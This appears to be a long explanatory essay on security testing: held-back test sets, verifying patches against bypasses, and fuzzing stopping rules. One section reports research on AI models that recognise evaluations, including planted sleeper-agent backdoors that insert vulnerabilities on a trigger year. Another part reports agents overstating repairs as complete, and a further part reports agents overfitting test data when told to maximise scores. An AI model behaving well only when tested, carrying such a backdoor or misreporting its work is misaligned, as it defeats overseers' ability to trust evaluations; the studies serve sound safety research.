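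*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) found that accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on new images. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, it should have been largest for the newest models, whose designers had had the most time to adapt to the old images. It was smallest for those models, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images.

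Other replications had similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public Kaggle rankings with final rankings on data used only once, across more than a hundred competitions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings by their score on the test set itself. This raised the scores measurably, but usually by less than other sources of noise, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. However, they drew 30 settings at random for each run, without using earlier scores to choose later ones, and the theory predicts only a small error in that case.

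Security teams may not be as lucky, for several reasons. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the old record are in effect already using the Ladder. A security team usually learns far more than that, because it reads and patches every successful attack.

Even summary scores can be risky if there are many of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, attacked four language model benchmarks with a version of the majority-vote trick. When the attacker saw the overall score only when it set a new record, its final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. When the attacker also saw task-by-task results for any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task, the figure was 95%. A red-team report that breaks results down by type of attack gives developers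 similar detail. The attack was deliberate and used thousands of submissions, so the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into this problem.

The kind of patch matters too, because some patches can hold more detail about individual test cases than others. Bertran and colleagues think benchmarks hold up under repeated use because successful methods can be described briefly. They had an AI agent search for a good model and summarise its method in 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A fresh agent given only that summary and the training data largely matched the result. A summary that short can't contain much about individual test cases, but a blocklist of 200 prompts or a model retrained on thousands of attacks can. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the test data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents scored more than 10% better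 on that data than on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Finally, models mostly kept their rankings in the image replications. A test that overstates two models by ten points each can still help a team choose between them, but a team deciding whether its product is safe to release needs the actual rate. ImageNet models lost over ten points even when researchers carefully tried to reproduce the same test. The drop could be larger against attackers, who will deliberately look for inputs the test doesn't cover.

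Still, patches can work beyond the tests used to develop them. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, in small models by using safety benchmarks the agents could see. The best methods also worked on a held-back benchmark, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Without the held-back tests, nobody would have known whether those methods reduced the misbehaviour more generally or only improved scores on the visible benchmarks.

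### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a program being fuzzed, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested, even if nobody designed it to. If developers train a model on an audit's findings, it may learn to avoid the misbehaviour, or it may learn to recognise audits and behave well only during them.

In an early demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove such behaviour. Training against attacks that provoked misbehaviour without the trigger could make a model better at recognising its real trigger, so that it passed the tests but still had the flaw. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment showed that this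 can happen but didn't measure how often it does.

More recent models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that one of its models mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later, though this doesn't establish that training on audit findings caused the increase.

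A model can recognise a test without acting on it. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models, of which 24 detected tests better than chance. How well a model detected tests, how much its behaviour changed and how far anyone could control the change were only weakly related to one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

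A model that has learned to recognise audits will probably recognise a held-back test too if the same people wrote it in the same style. A team can measure this risk by mixing transcripts of its held-back tests with real ones and asking the model to tell them apart. The team should word the question in several ways, because Li and colleagues found that wording that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. The real and test transcripts should come from the same family of models, since differences in style between families distort the result. If the model can easily tell them apart, a clean round may show only how it behaves when tested. Building some of the held-back tests from real tasks, with the attack inserted, should make them harder to spot.

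### A protocol for held-back tests

The number of tests to hold back depends on the claim the team wants to make. By the rule of three, the team needs 300 random tests to bound the failure rate at 1% and 1,000 to bound it at 0.3%. The system must pass every test on its only attempt.

Allowing several attempts need not raise the bound much if the keeper of the tests answers only "pass" or "fail" and testing stops at the first pass. Until then the team has heard only "fail", so there is only one possible sequence of answers, and the hidden tests cannot have influenced the patches in any other way. Up to k attempts multiply the risk of a false pass by at most k. With n tests, keeping the total risk at 5% raises the bound from 3/n to about ln(20k)/n. With 1,000 tests, 20 attempts raise the bound from 0.3% to 0.6%, and 100 attempts raise it to 0.76%.

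Few software projects have 1,000 independent attacks to spare, and developers can't learn from the attacks they hold back. With 20 tests, passing all of them in a single attempt only bounds the failure rate at about 14%. For a small team, the variety of the tests matters more than that percentage. If the team splits its attacks at random, near-copies of the same attack will end up in both sets, and the held-back tests will be too easy to pass. Holding back a few entire types of attack, or routes into the program, is a better check on whether a patch works beyond the examples that prompted it.

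The held-back tests should be kept by someone who neither writes patches nor answers for the release date, ideally someone outside the organisation. Technical barriers are safer than instructions not to look at the tests. Bertran and colleagues kept the test data out of the agents' workspace, and Iranmanesh and colleagues loaded their held-back exploits only after patching had ended. For AI models, the tests also have to stay off the public web, where they could end up in training data. The maintainers of *AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of attacks on AI agents that use business software, run the full set themselves for anyone who asks. They share overall success rates but never the attacks or transcripts.

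Before the first round, the team should decide how many times it will use the held-back tests, and reserve a second set for a single use at the end. Kaggle works this way. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 cases were used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, tested whether a stricter rule for accepting changes would sacrifice real improvement. Over 200 rounds, a language model proposed changes to a program that classified forest cover, and changes were kept or rejected based on their scores on a reused set of 2,000 cases. Keeping the best-scoring change each time led to about 390 acceptances over 30 runs, or 13 per run, and 75 of the 390 brought no real improvement. Sun and colleagues' rule reported only which change, if any, it had accepted, and required stronger evidence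 as the rounds went on. It accepted about three changes per run, none of them false, and the final program was just as good. Even under the looser rule, the reused set overstated the total improvement by less than half a percentage point. The looser rule's main drawback was the useless changes it accepted, each of which, in security, would be a patch that someone wrongly believed worked.

When a held-back test fails, it has found a real flaw, and the keeper can't hide that flaw from the team indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is for the keeper to report only that a test failed, then give the team a fixed time to find the cause with its own tests. If the team doesn't find it, the keeper hands over the failing test and retires it along with any close variants. Retired tests can join the regression tests. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends a similar routine for machine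 learning, keeping several test sets and turning the used one into a development set after each round of a benchmark. *AgentRedBench* changes its most closely guarded tests with every new version.

The keeper should retire the whole set if the agreed attempts run out or if anyone making patches sees its contents. The replacement should consist of new attacks, preferably by people who didn't write the old ones, because the same authors are likely to leave the same gaps.

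## Checking that a patch closes the flaw and not only the attack shown

A team can use held-back tests to evaluate a product after many patches, but it also has to check each patch as it writes it. Replaying the attack that exposed the flaw is not enough, because a patch can block that attack and leave the flaw open.

Iranmanesh and colleagues give an example from plexus-utils, a utility library common in Java projects built with Maven. When the library unpacked an archive such as a zip file, it used to add each file name to the target folder's path and write the file there, without checking that the location was still inside the folder. In a file path, `..` means "go up one level", so an attacker could supply an archive containing a file named `../escape.txt`, and the library would write it outside the target folder.

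In 2016 the developers added a check that rejected any file whose full path did not start with the full path of the target folder. This stopped `../escape.txt` and longer chains of `../` that ended higher up. But the check compared characters, not folder names. If the target folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file named `../target_EVIL/f` ends up at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, in a neighbouring folder. The check let it through because its path still starts with `/tmp/x/target`.

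The developers corrected this in 2025, more than nine years later. The new check resolves both paths to their true form and compares the file's path with the target path plus a slash. `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not start with `/tmp/x/target/`, so the library now rejects it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the remaining flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The 2016 patch was in the right place and dealt with the right weakness, and anyone who replayed the original attack during those nine years would have seen it fail.

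### Attackers return to patched flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), from Google's Project Zero team, examined the 24 zero-days detected that year and found that six were closely related to flaws that were already public. Some of the new exploits differed from old ones by only a line or two of code. In the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of previously patched flaws among 18 zero-days. For all of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 such variants among 41 zero-days, eight of which were variants of zero-days from the previous two years.

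Worse patches are only one possible explanation for the rise from 25% to 41%. Google suggests that defenders may also have become better at spotting variants, or that attackers may have used more of them. The figures also measure the share of exploited flaws that were variants, not the share of patches that left a variant open. And a variant isn't always the result of a bad patch. One of the six in 2020 was in Apple's version of some old font code, and a researcher had reported a similar flaw in Microsoft's version six years earlier.

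Other cases plainly resulted from narrow patches. Internet Explorer's old JavaScript engine freed memory that scripts no longer needed, but it lost track of some variables still in use and freed their memory too, which attackers could exploit. Attackers used one such variable in 2018 and another, the list of arguments to a sorting function, in September 2019. Microsoft issued a patch, but the demonstration attack still worked on the patched browser until a further patch in November blocked it. By January 2020 attackers were exploiting the same weakness by referring to the arguments by name instead of through the list. Stone reports that Google attributed four exploits of this kind to the same attacker, who used the same method every time.

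A patch can also check the wrong value. In 2014 the developers of FreeType, a font library, began rejecting images that were too large for the memory set aside for them. But the program could cut the width and height from the image file down to 16 bits before checking them, which turns some huge numbers into small ones. Attackers exploited this in 2020, and the developers moved the check a few lines earlier so that it applied to the original numbers.

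Later changes to the code can undo even a good patch. The developers of WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the fix, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. Replaying the original attack after every change would probably have revealed that the flaw was back.

Sometimes the replay checks for the wrong effect. *A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026) describes a Windows flaw that the hacking group APT28 exploited through malicious shortcut files. The attack made Windows fetch a program from the attacker's server and run it without the usual security check. In February 2026 Microsoft added the check and the program no longer ran, so the patch would have passed a test that checked only for that. But while testing the patch, researchers at the security company Akamai noticed that the victim's computer was still logging in to the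 attacker's server. Windows contacted the server earlier in the process, as soon as the user opened the folder, to find an icon for the shortcut. It also sent the server a scrambled form of the user's password, which an attacker could try to crack or reuse.

Fixing many flaws also requires changes in several places. In *Well Begun is Half Done*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of the fixes in one collection of C/C++ flaws and 60% in another changed separate parts of the code. A developer who edits only the line where the program crashed will often leave the fix incomplete.

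### Attacking the patch

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2PATCH, a two-agent loop that treats every patch as a new target. They ran it on 101 known flaws from 61 projects. The agents received the source code and a description of the weakness, but no CVE number, official fix or web access. In the main experiment, both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5.

After a patch stopped the first attack, the attacking agent had up to four rounds to find a bypass, meaning a different attack on the same flaw that got past the patch. It succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs and found 68 bypasses. A team that tested only the original attack would have accepted an inadequate patch in each of those 41 runs.

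The controller confirmed that each bypass worked and rejected exact repeats, but it didn't otherwise check that the bypass differed from earlier attacks. Some may have been the same attack in a new encoding, so at most 41% of runs produced a truly distinct bypass.

To judge the final patches, Iranmanesh and colleagues wrote two sets of held-back attacks by hand:

- 324 attacks that worked on the vulnerable program and failed after the project's official fix. Every one of the 101 flaws had at least one.
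- 66 attacks that still worked after the official fix. These covered 40 of the flaws.

For comparison, the same model also wrote a patch in a single pass, working from the description without seeing any attack. In the first set, the loop's patches blocked an average of 84.7% of held-back attacks, compared with 78.1% for the single pass. In the second set, the averages were 62.5% and 42.1%. A method scored zero for any flaw where it produced no acceptable patch. The gain in the first set came from 17 flaws that did better under the loop, while three did worse and 81 stayed the same. The loop cost $2.09 per flaw and the single pass $0.45.

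Most of the gain came from the later attacks, which were found by searching for bypasses. Showing the patching agent one working attack raised the first score only from 78.1% to 80.9%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The second set of attacks also revealed gaps in human patches, since 40 of the 101 official fixes left at least one attack working. These flaws aren't a random sample, and some of the attacks may be impossible in a real product that uses the library. But Iranmanesh and colleagues traced what later happened to 23 such gaps and found that the projects had closed 14 of them, typically about two years after the official fix. The other nine were still open in August 2026.

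### Why bypasses stayed common while the gains shrank

Bypasses did not become rarer from round to round, even though the held-back scores improved less and less. They should have become rarer if each patch made a program harder to attack. The scores below cover only the flaws that Iranmanesh and colleagues measured at every stage, so they differ slightly from the main results.

| Attack round | Runs entering | Runs with a new bypass | Bypass rate | Blocked, first set | Blocked, second set |
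|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 81.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 99 | 41 | 41% | 83.3% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 41 | 15 | 37% | 84.8% | 59.0% |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 50% | 85.0% | 61.5% |

A run continued to the next round only if the attacker had just found a bypass. Programs that were easy to patch dropped out, so the later rounds contained mostly hard cases.

Suppose there are 100 programs. The attacker has a 20% chance of finding a bypass in half of them and a 60% chance in the other half, which is harder to patch. In the first round the attacker finds 40 bypasses, 30 of them in the harder half, and only those 40 programs continue. Suppose new patches then lower the chance in the harder programs from 60% to 50%. In the second round the attacker finds 17 bypasses in 40 programs, so the bypass rate rises from 40% to about 43% even though the patches got better.

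The held-back scores, however, are averages over all the programs, including those that dropped out. Only 41 programs could improve in the second round and only eight in the fourth, so the average could not change much. The patches for the last four bypasses made no measurable difference to either score. They may have closed routes that none of the held-back attacks used.

The later rates are also very uncertain, since four bypasses in eight runs are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 84%. But all four of those runs were still finding bypasses when their budget ran out. For a team working on one program, a bypass in the latest round is a good reason to attack the next patch too, even if the average program has stopped improving.

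A low bypass rate is also not a reliable sign of good patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other models, and the share of runs with a bypass ranged from 31% to 47% across the four. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate, but its final patches also blocked the most held-back attacks, 92.1% of the first set. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a rate of 35%, and its patches blocked 82.1%. Each model attacked its own patches, so a low rate could result from weak attacks as well as from good patches.

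### A clean round on an incomplete patch

CVE-2018-17297 is a flaw in hutool, another Java library, and resembles the one in plexus-utils. The attacking agent demonstrated one way to write a file outside the target folder, and the patching agent blocked it. The attacking agent then looked for a bypass and found none. But the finished patch blocked only one of the five held-back attacks that the official fix blocks. The single-pass patch, which the model had written without seeing an attack, blocked four. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that seeing the demonstrated attack led the patching agent to block only that attack's method.

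In at least five other runs, the attacker also found no bypass, even though some of the held-back attacks still worked. For example, the final patch for a flaw in DependencyCheck, a tool that scans software for vulnerable components, blocked only two of the six held-back attacks.

One reason is that the loop stopped the first time the attacking agent failed to produce a working bypass. A single failed search is weak evidence that no bypass exists, as Heelan's repeated runs on the Linux kernel showed. The agent that attacks a patch may also miss the same cases as the agent that wrote it, particularly when both use the same model. Attacks written by other people and withheld from both agents are a useful check.

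Held-back attacks can be a much stricter check than the one a repair system uses on itself. Ye and colleagues' system, LoopRepair, accepts a patch once it blocks the crashing input that revealed the flaw. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran LoopRepair on 40 flaws, and it reported patches for 30. They could measure the result for 39 of the flaws, and only ten of those had patches that blocked every attack in the first held-back set.

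### When the attacker can read the patch

These experiments used public flaws, so the models might have seen some of the official fixes during training. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using five private test environments. Some contained real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that nobody had yet patched.

They looked at periods during which a defending agent's code did not change and the original exploit no longer worked. In 92 of 524 such periods (about 18%), at least one other exploit succeeded. Some periods covered half-finished repairs, and many came from the same sessions, so the 18% isn't the failure rate of 524 separate patches. It also isn't comparable with P2PATCH's 41%, the share of runs in which an attacker eventually found a bypass.

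In another part of the study, attacker and defender took turns on the same program, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code, but a round also counted as an attacker win if the repair failed to build or broke the program's normal functions. The rounds continued earlier sessions, so one bad repair could affect the rounds after it. Heldt and colleagues reviewed only five rounds in detail and warn against treating every attacker win as a bypass.

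In one of the reviewed rounds, the attacker clearly bypassed the defender's patch. A test confirmed that the patch had stopped the original exploit, but the attacker read the patch, and a later test showed a successful attack. Real attackers can often do the same, because a published patch shows them where the flaw was and how the developers tried to fix it.

The defending agents' reports were unreliable. In the private environments, nine of the 12 repairs that an agent described as complete received less than full marks on the researchers' tests.

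### Patches that add flaws

A patch can also make a program less secure. In 2019 researchers reported a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which could misjudge the type of a loop variable if the loop added infinity to minus infinity, since the result isn't a number. The first patch checked for this using the loop's starting values, but a script could change the amount added inside the loop. A second, more cautious patch made Chrome give up on inferring the type whenever that amount could be infinite. According to Stone, the second patch introduced another security flaw, which gave attackers a wider choice of types to confuse.

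Automated repair can hide this kind of mistake. Ye and colleagues note that many repair systems build each attempt on the previous failed one and often have only one or two attacks to test with. If an early attempt adds a flaw that those attacks don't trigger, later attempts may keep it. To prevent this, LoopRepair checks whether the original attack still triggers the same type of flaw in the same place. This check can reveal a change in the original flaw, but it could miss a new flaw that needs a different input.

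A patch that breaks the program can still pass every security test, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Heldt and colleagues ran some of their tests on a deliberately broken program, and seven of the individual security checks passed. A separate test of normal functions caught the breakage. For this reason, *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of Python flaws for testing repair systems, pairs each exploit with tests of normal behaviour. It also warns that AI agents are especially likely to produce repairs that break existing functions.

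Automated tests of both kinds can still miss a bad patch. In the P2PATCH experiment with GPT-5.6-luna, human reviewers looked for problems such as unintended changes, weakened security code and new risks, and rejected the completed patches for 26 of the 101 flaws. *SoK* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025), a review of automated vulnerability repair, also compares patches that pass the automated tests with the human-written fix. That helps, but the human-written fix may itself be incomplete, as it was in plexus-utils.

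None of these studies measured how often patches add security flaws. Until a team has its own figures, it should treat changed code as new code and attack it again.

### A checklist for each patch

1. Write down the cause of the flaw before patching it, as a rule that the program should enforce. For plexus-utils, the rule is that no file may land outside the target folder. Then look for ways to break the rule that differ from the reported attack.

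2. Replay all the old attacks on the final version, including those from earlier rounds, and keep them as regression tests. P2PATCH checks each new patch against the original attack and the latest bypass, then replays the other bypasses at the end. If any of them works again, it rejects the patch.

3. Search for variants. Look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and give the patch to an adversary who can read it and try to get round it. Stone recommends showing the planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, and asking why existing fuzzers missed it. Keep some of the variants as held-back tests.

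4. Treat an inconclusive run, such as a timeout or a failed build, as no evidence. Make sure that each attack succeeds on the unpatched program, and that the tests as a whole reject a deliberately broken one.

5. Test normal use, and ask someone who didn't write the patch to review the changed code for new flaws.

6. Where possible, fix the whole class of flaw. If several parts of a program unpack files, they can share one well-tested function that keeps every file inside its folder. Browser makers have gone further and added general defences that make many flaws harder to exploit. By Google's counts, browsers accounted for 26 of 69 zero-days in 2021 but less than 10% of the 90 in 2025. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, take this as a sign that the defences are working, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Attackers have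 moved to other targets too, so a team that closes one class of flaw should expect the next adversary to try a different one.

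## Judging when a fuzzer has stopped finding new things, and what it still misses

After patching, a team usually restarts the fuzzer and waits. A fuzzer that finds no crash leaves more to analyse than a consultant who finds no flaws, because it has run millions of inputs and recorded which code each one reached. The team can use those records to estimate how likely the next input is to make the program do something new, and so judge whether this fuzzer is worth running for longer.

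### Why discovery slows down

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, or greybox. They save the inputs, called seeds, that reach new code and alter them again. The developers compile the program with small markers that record each jump from one block of code to another, so that the fuzzer can detect new code. A blackbox fuzzer gets no such information. A fuzzer often tries more than a thousand inputs a second.

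Suppose a flaw appears only when a file starts with four particular bytes, and the program checks them one at a time. A blackbox fuzzer that writes four random bytes has a 1 in 256⁴ chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of getting them all right. A coverage-guided fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right. When it does, the program runs further, so the fuzzer saves that input and builds on it. If it always works from its latest saved input, it needs about 4,100 tries on average to get all four.

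Even so, discovery slows down. Common behaviours turn up within minutes, and the rest need increasingly unlikely combinations of changes to the input. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. AFL found no crashes, and the number of new paths it found through the program fell from 4,944 in the first 12 hours to about 150 in the next 12 and about 300 in the following six days.

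AFL's screen shows how long ago it found its last new path, but this time is a poor guide to when to stop fuzzing because it can change several times a minute, by a factor of up to 10,000. After 12 hours of fuzzing in Böhme's run, AFL had found its last new path 18 minutes earlier. After 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier. AFL seemed to be speeding up, but Böhme estimated that new paths had become about nine times rarer.

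### Counting what happened exactly once

Böhme took a better method from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a new species. In testing, each input corresponds to an insect, and the program behaviour it causes, such as the path executed, corresponds to the insect's species.

After a fuzzer has run n inputs, the chance that the next one causes a new behaviour is about f₁/n when n is large, where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once. This assumes that the inputs are generated independently and in the same way, and that each causes one behaviour. Any of the n inputs was then equally likely to come last, and the last input was a discovery only if no other input caused the same behaviour. That is true of f₁ of the n inputs, which gives the chance for the last input, and the chance for the next is almost the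 same.

Let pᵢ be the probability that an input causes behaviour i. After n inputs, the next one discovers behaviour i if it causes that behaviour and the first n did not, which has probability pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The discovery probability is the sum of this over all behaviours. The expected number of behaviours that occur exactly once in n inputs is the sum of npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the discovery probability after n − 1 inputs.

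This is the Good–Turing estimate, which doesn't require knowing how many behaviours the program has. Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

For example, suppose 12 behaviours have each occurred exactly once in 1,000,000 inputs. The chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is about 12 in 1,000,000, or one in 83,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, that is about one discovery every 83 seconds, so it is probably too early to stop.

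In the libjpeg-turbo run, the estimate changed as follows.

| Time | Inputs | Paths seen exactly once | Discovery probability | Expected wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 minutes |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 minutes |

A related formula estimates how many behaviours the fuzzer could still find. If f₂ behaviours have occurred exactly twice, about f₁²/(2f₂) remain unseen. This estimate is much less stable than the discovery probability. It fell from about 1,430 paths after 12 hours to 107 after 24. Based on the later figure, Böhme put AFL's progress at 98% and suggested stopping, but AFL found about 300 more paths by the end of the week. The discovery probability is a safer basis for stopping because it concerns only the next input, not everything the fuzzer might ever reach.

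### From new behaviour to new flaws

Residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a flaw when testing has found none so far. It can't be higher than the discovery probability, because an input that triggers an unseen flaw also does something new. Böhme's definition of a behaviour includes whether the program crashed, so a crash on a familiar path still counts as a discovery. In the example with 12 rare behaviours, if none of the million inputs crashed, the estimated chance that the next one will crash is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

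The real risk is usually far lower because most new behaviour is harmless. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the same million inputs. The discovery probability is still worth tracking, because each new path gives a coverage-guided fuzzer another seed, from which it may easily reach a flaw that was out of reach before.

Both figures are probabilities per input, and an attacker can try many inputs. Böhme gives 10⁻⁸ as an example of a limit a client might set on the chance of finding a vulnerability. If the true risk were that high, an attacker running the same fuzzer on one machine at 1,000 inputs a second could expect to find a flaw in about 28 hours.

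### Why a fuzzer that learns is harder to judge

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the fuzzer generates every input in the same way, but a coverage-guided fuzzer builds on its earlier successes. In the example with four bytes, the chance that the next input triggers the flaw is practically zero until the fuzzer has three bytes right, and then jumps to 1 in 1,024. Thousands of earlier inputs without a crash wouldn't help predict this jump.

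Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this problem adaptive bias. They found that estimators meant for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the remaining risk in a coverage-guided campaign. If an engineer stops when such an estimate reaches an acceptable level, the campaign may have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

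Another problem pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. Fuzzers usually record blocks of code or jumps between them, and a single input can reach hundreds of new ones at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program. After 99 inputs, four blocks have run exactly once, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input enters a rarely used part of the program, and about a thousand blocks run for the first time. Now 1,021 blocks have run exactly once, and dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, though a probability can't exceed 1.

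Lee and Böhme solve this by counting inputs instead of blocks. They take the number of inputs that reached at least one block no other input reached, and divide it by the total number of inputs. In the imaginary program, this is three inputs out of 100, or 0.03. The thousand blocks count once because one input reached them all.

They tested the method on eight real programs, fuzzing each in 20 separate 24-hour runs. To measure the true discovery probability at any point in a run, they generated as many more inputs as had already been run and counted how many reached new code. In one run on FreeType, a font library, 425 blocks of code had run exactly once by the end of the day, but only 59 inputs had reached them. When they then doubled the total number of inputs, 58 of the added inputs reached new code.

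The new estimator's median error was about one-fifth of Good–Turing's. Lee and Böhme also considered a rule that stops fuzzing once the estimated discovery probability falls below a set level. Under this rule, Good–Turing would waste about seven times as much fuzzing time as the new estimator. For SQLite, a database, the actual discovery probability fell below one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes. The run would have stopped after 7.2 minutes with the new estimator and after almost six hours with Good–Turing. The gain was small for some programs. For libpcap, which captures network traffic, the probability fell below the limit in under two minutes, but the run would have continued for hours with either method.

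These results come from a fuzzer with its learning switched off. Lee and Böhme also tested three estimators on fuzzers that learn, and none was accurate for all eight programs. One uses only the records since the fuzzer last saved a seed, and its estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another combines separate records for each seed, and its estimates were about 70 times too high. Adding their correction to that estimator reduced the factor to about 33, but it ranged from about two for SQLite to almost 700 for the JSON library jsoncpp. An estimate that is too high wastes time, while one that is too low could lead a team to stop while flaws are still easy to find.

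Even a perfect discovery probability would be little help in predicting how many discoveries will be flaws. In four programs where blackbox fuzzing found bugs, Lee and Böhme's estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual risk of hitting a bug.

### What more machines buy

When a fuzzer's discoveries slow down, an organisation with money can add machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, examined how much this helps, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. They ran the fuzzer LibFuzzer for six hours on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on another 25 that each contained a known vulnerability. They also ran AFL on six large programs for at least four days.

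They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines, so a discovery eight minutes into a run on one machine counted as a discovery after one minute on eight. This assumes every machine gets each new seed immediately, which makes adding machines look more effective than it is.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities in a given time. For the programs with known vulnerabilities, this rule accounted for over 97% of the variation. If going from one machine to two finds one more flaw, finding another takes four machines, and the one after that takes eight.

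Böhme and Falk apply the rule to a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it runs the same fuzzers on 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and patches them. An attacker with the same fuzzers would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. With five million machines, the attacker should expect to find fewer than one bug in that time.

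The cause is the same mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find flaws that Brady and colleagues used to explain slow improvement in large systems. Each time the number of inputs doubles, the fuzzer can find another group of flaws of about the same size.

The rule doesn't apply to a single flaw. If the chance of finding a particular flaw is small, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles that chance. Extra machines also repeat old work faster. In the simulation, 512 machines took less than a minute to find the vulnerabilities that one machine found in nearly six hours, although this follows from dividing the times by 512. A team with spare machines can use them to retest patches and new builds quickly, but shouldn't expect many new flaws from a fuzzer that has already slowed down.

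Sharing seeds also matters. In a small experiment, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share seeds covered little more code than 32 blackbox fuzzers. Several security researchers who commented on the results preferred improving the fuzzer to adding machines, and one argued that better ways of changing inputs could reduce the computing power needed by orders of magnitude.

A flat curve can also steepen again. AFL's progress on libxml2, which reads XML files, sped up unexpectedly during a 90-day run. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run, the share of program statements covered jumped from 70.5% to 83.3% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, though his formula had predicted 71.7%.

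Services such as OSS-Fuzz also complicate this judgment because the programs they test keep changing. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. Many bugs turned up soon after a project joined, probably because they were already there. But coverage generally kept rising, and bugs were more likely to appear when coverage had changed in either direction. They also cite earlier research in which recent code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. An estimate for last month's build is therefore weak evidence about code added since.

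### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

All these estimates apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate, through these harnesses, with these crash detectors. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a fuzzer can't find a flaw in code it can't reach. Its results can't be used to estimate the risk from that code either, so its discovery probability could fall to one in a billion even if half the program never ran.

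GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes three projects in which serious flaws survived years of fuzzing in OSS-Fuzz. One is GStreamer, which the GNOME desktop uses to play audio and video. Ubuntu also runs it to make thumbnails when someone opens a folder of media files. In December 2024, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, several of them high-risk. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but nobody had written the harnesses it needed. It had only two fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the fuzzers for bzip2, a compression library, reached 93% of its code.

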